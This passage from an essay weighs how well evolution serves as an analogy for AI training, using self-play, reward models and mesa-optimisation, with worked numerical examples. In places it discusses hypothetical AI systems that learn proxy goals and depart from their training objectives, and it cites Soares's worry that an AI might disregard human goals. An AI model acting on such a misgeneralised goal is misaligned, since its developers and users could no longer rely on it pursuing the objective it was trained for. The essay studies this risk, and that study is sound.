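Fowler, in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, raises a different objection. An influential 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defines an optimiser as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A developer can point to the code that calculates a loss, but nothing in nature contains a formula for fitness. Fowler adds that evolution can cycle, which a process that always moves downhill on one fixed surface cannot do. In side-blotched lizards, for example, the most common throat colour changes in a repeating order.

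A commenter on Fowler's post replies that it makes no difference whether the objective is written down. For example, a program that repeatedly replaces y with y × (1.5 − xy²/2) finds 1/√x, although that goal appears nowhere in its code. If x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, y becomes 0.472, then 0.498, and approaches 0.5, which is 1/√4. The commenter suggests requiring only that we can work out the objective by inspecting the mechanism, without running the whole process.

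That test resembles the earlier requirement that nobody choose an optimisation target after the fact. Selection passes the test when fitnesses are constant, but not when types replace one another in a cycle.

The same commenter asks whether Fowler would call AlphaZero's training optimisation. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so the best way to play kept changing as its opponent changed. Fowler admits to losing substantial confidence in the original argument because of this example. Fowler still sees one difference, which is that a programmer could edit the definition of checkmate in AlphaZero's training, whereas changing what selection favours would require changing the environment.

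### Four kinds of training

Much of this dispute arises because "objective" can mean either the rule that converts results into a score or the ranking of possible systems that the rule produces. The ranking can change even when the rule stays the same.

| Kind of training | Is the scoring rule fixed? | Is the ranking of systems fixed? | Closest biological case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on fixed data | Yes | Yes | Asexual types with constant fitnesses |
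| Reinforcement learning by one system in a constant environment | Yes | Yes, even though the data change | Animals that choose among habitats of constant quality |
| Self-play | Yes | Not if the score depends on the current opponent | Frequency-dependent selection |
| Reinforcement learning with a retrained reward model | No | Not necessarily | A changing environment, or coevolution if the changes respond to the system |

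Suppose a system outputs one number, and its training examples are 2 and 4. Its loss is the average squared error, which is lowest, at 1, when the output is 3. While the examples stay fixed, each possible output has one loss, and training moves towards the lowest. If the developers replace the examples with 6 and 8, the loss for an output of 3 rises to 17 and the best output becomes 7. The same formula now ranks the outputs differently. Another commenter on Fowler's post compares this to evolution in a changing environment, with reproductive success as the fixed formula and the environment as the data.

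In reinforcement learning, a system's choices determine the data it learns from. Suppose a program chooses between two games, one that it wins 60% of the time and one that it wins 30% of the time. If it picks the better game with probability x, its overall chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.3x. As x rises, the program gets less data about the worse game, but the chance of winning for each value of x stays the same. The target is therefore fixed, although a program that rarely tries a game may misjudge how often it would win.

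*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes a form of this training in use by early 2025, in which software checks the results, for example by verifying a mathematical proof or testing whether a program works. According to the review, OpenAI probably trained its o1 model on problems with known answers. The model then did better on new problems in science and mathematics, but reportedly slightly worse at poetry. Training against a fixed standard on one kind of task doesn't necessarily improve performance on another.

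A program that learns rock-paper-scissors through self-play, by finding the move that beats its previous version, goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version beats the one before, but the program makes no lasting progress. It also averages 50% against a copy of itself whatever it has learned, for the same reason that mean fitness relative to the population mean is always 1. Developers can address this by testing new versions against saved old ones, much as Lenski's team tested evolved bacteria against a frozen ancestor.

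In games with fixed rules, a program can also be judged by how well it does against the opponent best able to beat it. By this standard, choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors scores 50% and always playing rock scores zero. Biologists cannot apply this standard to organisms because they cannot list every rival that might evolve. Self-play does not automatically improve a program by this standard. AlphaZero became very strong instead of cycling through strategies, but, as Fowler's critic notes, nothing in the set-up guaranteed this.

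Two competing networks can get stuck in a similar loop. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network may keep producing a single convincing image until the second learns to reject it, then switch to another, and eventually return to the earlier image.

**Retrained reward models.** No simple formula can score how much people like an answer, so developers often ask people to compare answers and train a reward model to predict their judgements. They then train the main system to get high scores from the reward model. If they later retrain the reward model on new comparisons, the meaning of its scores may change. Gains before and after retraining would then be in different units, like the gains that Fisher's theorem measures in different generations.

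But if people's preferences have stayed the same and the new reward model predicts them better, the developers have improved their measurement of a fixed standard. Evolution has no equivalent, because current fitnesses don't approximate any intended standard. Preferences can also shift in response to the system. Fowler imagines readers who want lighter prose after reading dense jargon, and more formal prose after reading something light. Training would then swing back and forth, because whichever style was common would lose its appeal.

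### What happens to the premise

The claim that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness is reasonable if it means that selection in each generation favoured alleles that increased it. Even then, it is exactly true only under certain conditions, such as when the effects of helping are additive. The claim is wrong if it means that a single fixed score rose throughout human evolution. Yudkowsky's phrase "one thing and nothing else" makes evolution sound more like minimising a loss on fixed data than the biology supports. Self-play is a better comparison, because its scoring rule stays the same while the value of each strategy changes.

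A defender of the premise also has to say whether the one thing is a number of descendants or a share of the population. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 post by Jacob Cannell, draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that humans are a success for evolution because they have become so numerous. They are a success by number, but selection within a species changes how large a share of the population has each trait, and it can do that equally well while the population shrinks. Population growth therefore isn't evidence that selection achieved what it was selecting for.

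*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* (2024) discusses whether selection targets relative fitness at all, and suggests that success relative to one's own species may be a target only where reproduction is sexual. But types A and B in the earlier examples were asexual, and relative fitness still determined how their shares changed.

### What happens to the conclusion

The weak conclusion about AI does not depend on the premise of a fixed target. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is green. "Go to the exit" and "go to the green thing" earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from the reward which of the two the program has learned. In a later maze with a red exit and a green wall, the two would lead the program to different places. The objective never changed, but it did not determine what the program would do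 outside the training mazes.

This weakens Sotala's suggestion that an AI system should stick to its objective more reliably than humans because its developers can keep the objective constant. A constant objective does prevent traits favoured by an old standard from persisting under a new one. But it doesn't determine what a system will do when two goals that always led to the same actions in training require different ones. Varying the training conditions while keeping the objective the same helps with that. For example, if some exits in training were red, a system that went to green things would sometimes fail.

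The shifting standard does not explain away the human example either. Fur that was useful in the cold can become a burden in the heat, but sex led to children in both climates. That link was stable for a very long time before modern contraception weakened it. Fowler's critic similarly argues that the human drives for love and friendship did not come from evolutionary cycles.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares grants that natural selection is not really an optimiser and cannot want anything. He says this does not improve matters, because an AI system might likewise decide that humans are too incoherent to have clear goals, and might not care about those goals anyway. This is a reason to worry about a system that already has other goals, but it does not make training more likely to produce such a system.

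The strong conclusion has much less support. Human evolution is a single case, so we cannot infer from it how often trained systems will abandon their objectives, or how far they will depart from them. It would also differ from AI training even if every type's fitness had stayed constant. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but this learning is lost when a generation dies, and selection only slightly alters the mix of traits in the next. AI training adjusts the system itself and keeps the results.

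A critic writing in 2026 argues that analogies with evolution are now unnecessary, because researchers can study how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations. They could, for example, train programs in mazes with green exits and test them in mazes with red ones, and the result would not depend on whether evolution had a target.
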